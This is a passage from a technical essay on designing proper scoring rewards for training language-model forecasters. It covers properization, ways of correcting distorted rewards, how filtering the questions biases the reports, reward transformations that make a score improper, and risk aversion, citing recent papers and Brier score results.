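The repair also can't restore information that the flawed score discarded. Under the boldness bonus, 100% is the best report for every belief of at least 90%. The repaired score is therefore the same for all reports from 90% to 100% (0.1 if the event happens and −0.9 if it doesn't), which makes it only weakly proper there. Adding a small Brier term would make it strictly proper. If the log reward is used instead of the Brier reward, the same bonus gives each belief a different best report, so the repaired score is already strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting give a more extreme example, the distance score, which has only two best reports, 0% and 100%. Properization turns it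 into a score that depends only on whether the report is on the right side of 50%.

Properization fails when a score has no best report. Suppose a forecaster predicts a price by stating a mean and a variance, and the penalty is the squared error divided by the stated variance. Stating a larger variance always lowers the expected penalty, so no forecast is best. If the designer caps the variance, every forecaster's best report uses the cap. The repaired score is then ordinary squared error, which elicits the mean but not the variance.

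The program must also be able to calculate what every other report would have earned. This is easy when a formula sets the whole reward, but much harder when part of the reward comes from an AI judge's opinion of the written explanation.

### Undoing the distortion afterwards

If a model has already trained on a flawed reward that still leads it to give a different report for each belief, the designer can try to recover its beliefs from its reports. For example, if the reward was tripled whenever the event happened, dividing the odds of each report by three turns a reported 43% back into a belief of 20%.

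The correction can move a report further from the model's belief if training stopped before the model reached its best report. Suppose training began with honest reports of 20% and has so far moved them to 25%. The inverse formula turns 25% into 10%, which is further from the belief than 25% was. Training may also have moved reports further on common kinds of question than on rare ones, in which case no single formula is right for all of them. Properization avoids these problems because the program applies the distortion exactly, and the model only has to learn to state its belief.

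A designer could instead estimate the correction from resolved questions that the model did not train on. Xu and colleagues describe a separate calibrator of this kind, which reads text and outperformed a model fine-tuned for forecasting. They also call for comparing calibrators with proper-score training using the same data, model and computing budget. A calibrator can make reports match observed frequencies on average. But if the reward leads the model to give the same report for different beliefs, the calibrator can't tell those beliefs apart without other evidence about the question.

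### Choosing the questions

Forecasters have little to gain from researching some questions. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to gain q(1 − q) by learning the answer outright. This gain is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and about 0.02 at 2%.

*Do Your Own Research* removes near-certain questions before training. Its 2,113 training questions come from Polymarket, and each had a market price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. The model does not see the price. Honest reporting is still optimal because the filter depends only on the price, which is fixed before the model makes its forecast, and the Brier reward on the remaining questions is unchanged.

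Filtering questions by a price the model cannot see changes the honest probability. Suppose that among questions with the same visible evidence, 80% have a market price of 2% and 20% have a price of 20%, and the market is well calibrated. Without the filter, the event happens 5.6% of the time. The filter keeps only the questions priced at 20%, so the model should learn to report 20%. That report is honest for the training questions but much too high for unfiltered ones. A forecaster that saw the price would not be misled, because it would already know which questions pass the filter.

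Filtering questions by outcome can mislead even a well-informed forecaster. Discarding "no" questions to balance the data tilts the best report towards "yes", as with Turtel and colleagues' data, discussed earlier. A subtler version is to discard questions on which the model did badly, assuming they are faulty. If this removes half the cases in which a 70% event fails to happen, the best report for that event becomes 82%. Likewise, the best report for a 30% event becomes 18%, so this filtering pushes forecasts towards the extremes.

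Even a safe filter that removes easy questions makes the trivial forecast harder to beat, because close questions have the noisiest outcomes. Without seeing the market price, the trained model in *Do Your Own Research* had a Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better) on 265 test questions, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.250. On the 104 questions with prices between 30% and 70%, the trained model had a wider lead over the other models but scored 0.274, further behind the constant forecast. Training did reduce its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

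### When a slightly improper reward trains better

Developers often add patches because training goes wrong without them. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning often produced malformed gibberish, even after an extensive search for better settings. The paper's reward combines a Brier-based term, a bonus for correct answers to preserve accuracy, and a penalty for gibberish. These additions need not distort confidence, as long as the correctness bonus is large enough and honest answers can avoid the penalty.

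Other patches made for stability can be more harmful. *Double-Calibration* (2026) passes its whole reward, which lies between 0 and 1, through an S-shaped curve whose output lies between −1 and 2, in order "to stabilize optimization". Applying such a curve to a proper score can make it improper. Suppose the reward is 1 − (p − y)² and the curve is the logistic function with a slope parameter of 10. The curve flattens near the top, so the difference between a good score and an excellent one shrinks. A forecaster who believes 70% then does best by reporting about 54%, which is a nearly trivial forecast. With a slope of 4, the best report is about 61%.

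Risk aversion can also lead a person to misreport. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an analyst who earns 100 × (1 − (p − y)²), where p is the reported probability that a project succeeds and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it fails. The analyst believes the probability is 75%. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers it. If the designer knows how risk-averse the analyst is, they can adjust the payments to restore honesty. If not, they need a score that works for every level of risk aversion. Liu and Saona prove that, for the kind of risk aversion they study, such a score can reveal little more than which side of 50% the belief is on.

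The designer chooses the curve in training, so they can leave it out. To put rewards between −1 and 2, they can multiply a score between 0 and 1 by 3 and subtract 1, which doesn't change the best report. They can also use the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. There are then only two possible rewards, so no increasing curve can change which report is best, but the lottery adds noise to every update.

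It can still be reasonable to accept a small distortion. The best-calibrated model that Turtel and colleagues trained was still off by 4.3 percentage points, while a distance bonus with a weight of 0.01 shifts the best report by only half a point in most cases. If such a bonus kept training stable enough to remove even one point of error, the forecasts would be better calibrated overall. Focal loss is popular for a similar reason, since it can improve calibration in practice despite distorting the best report.

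The argument depends on the patch having a small effect on reports, which a small weight doesn't guarantee, as the prize for bold correct calls showed. Unlike ordinary training error, the distortion doesn't go away with more data, and longer training brings the model closer to the distorted optimum. Averaging several forecasts won't cancel it either, because it pushes each of them the same way. A designer who needs the patch to get training started can remove it for the final stage, if enough training remains for the reports to move back.
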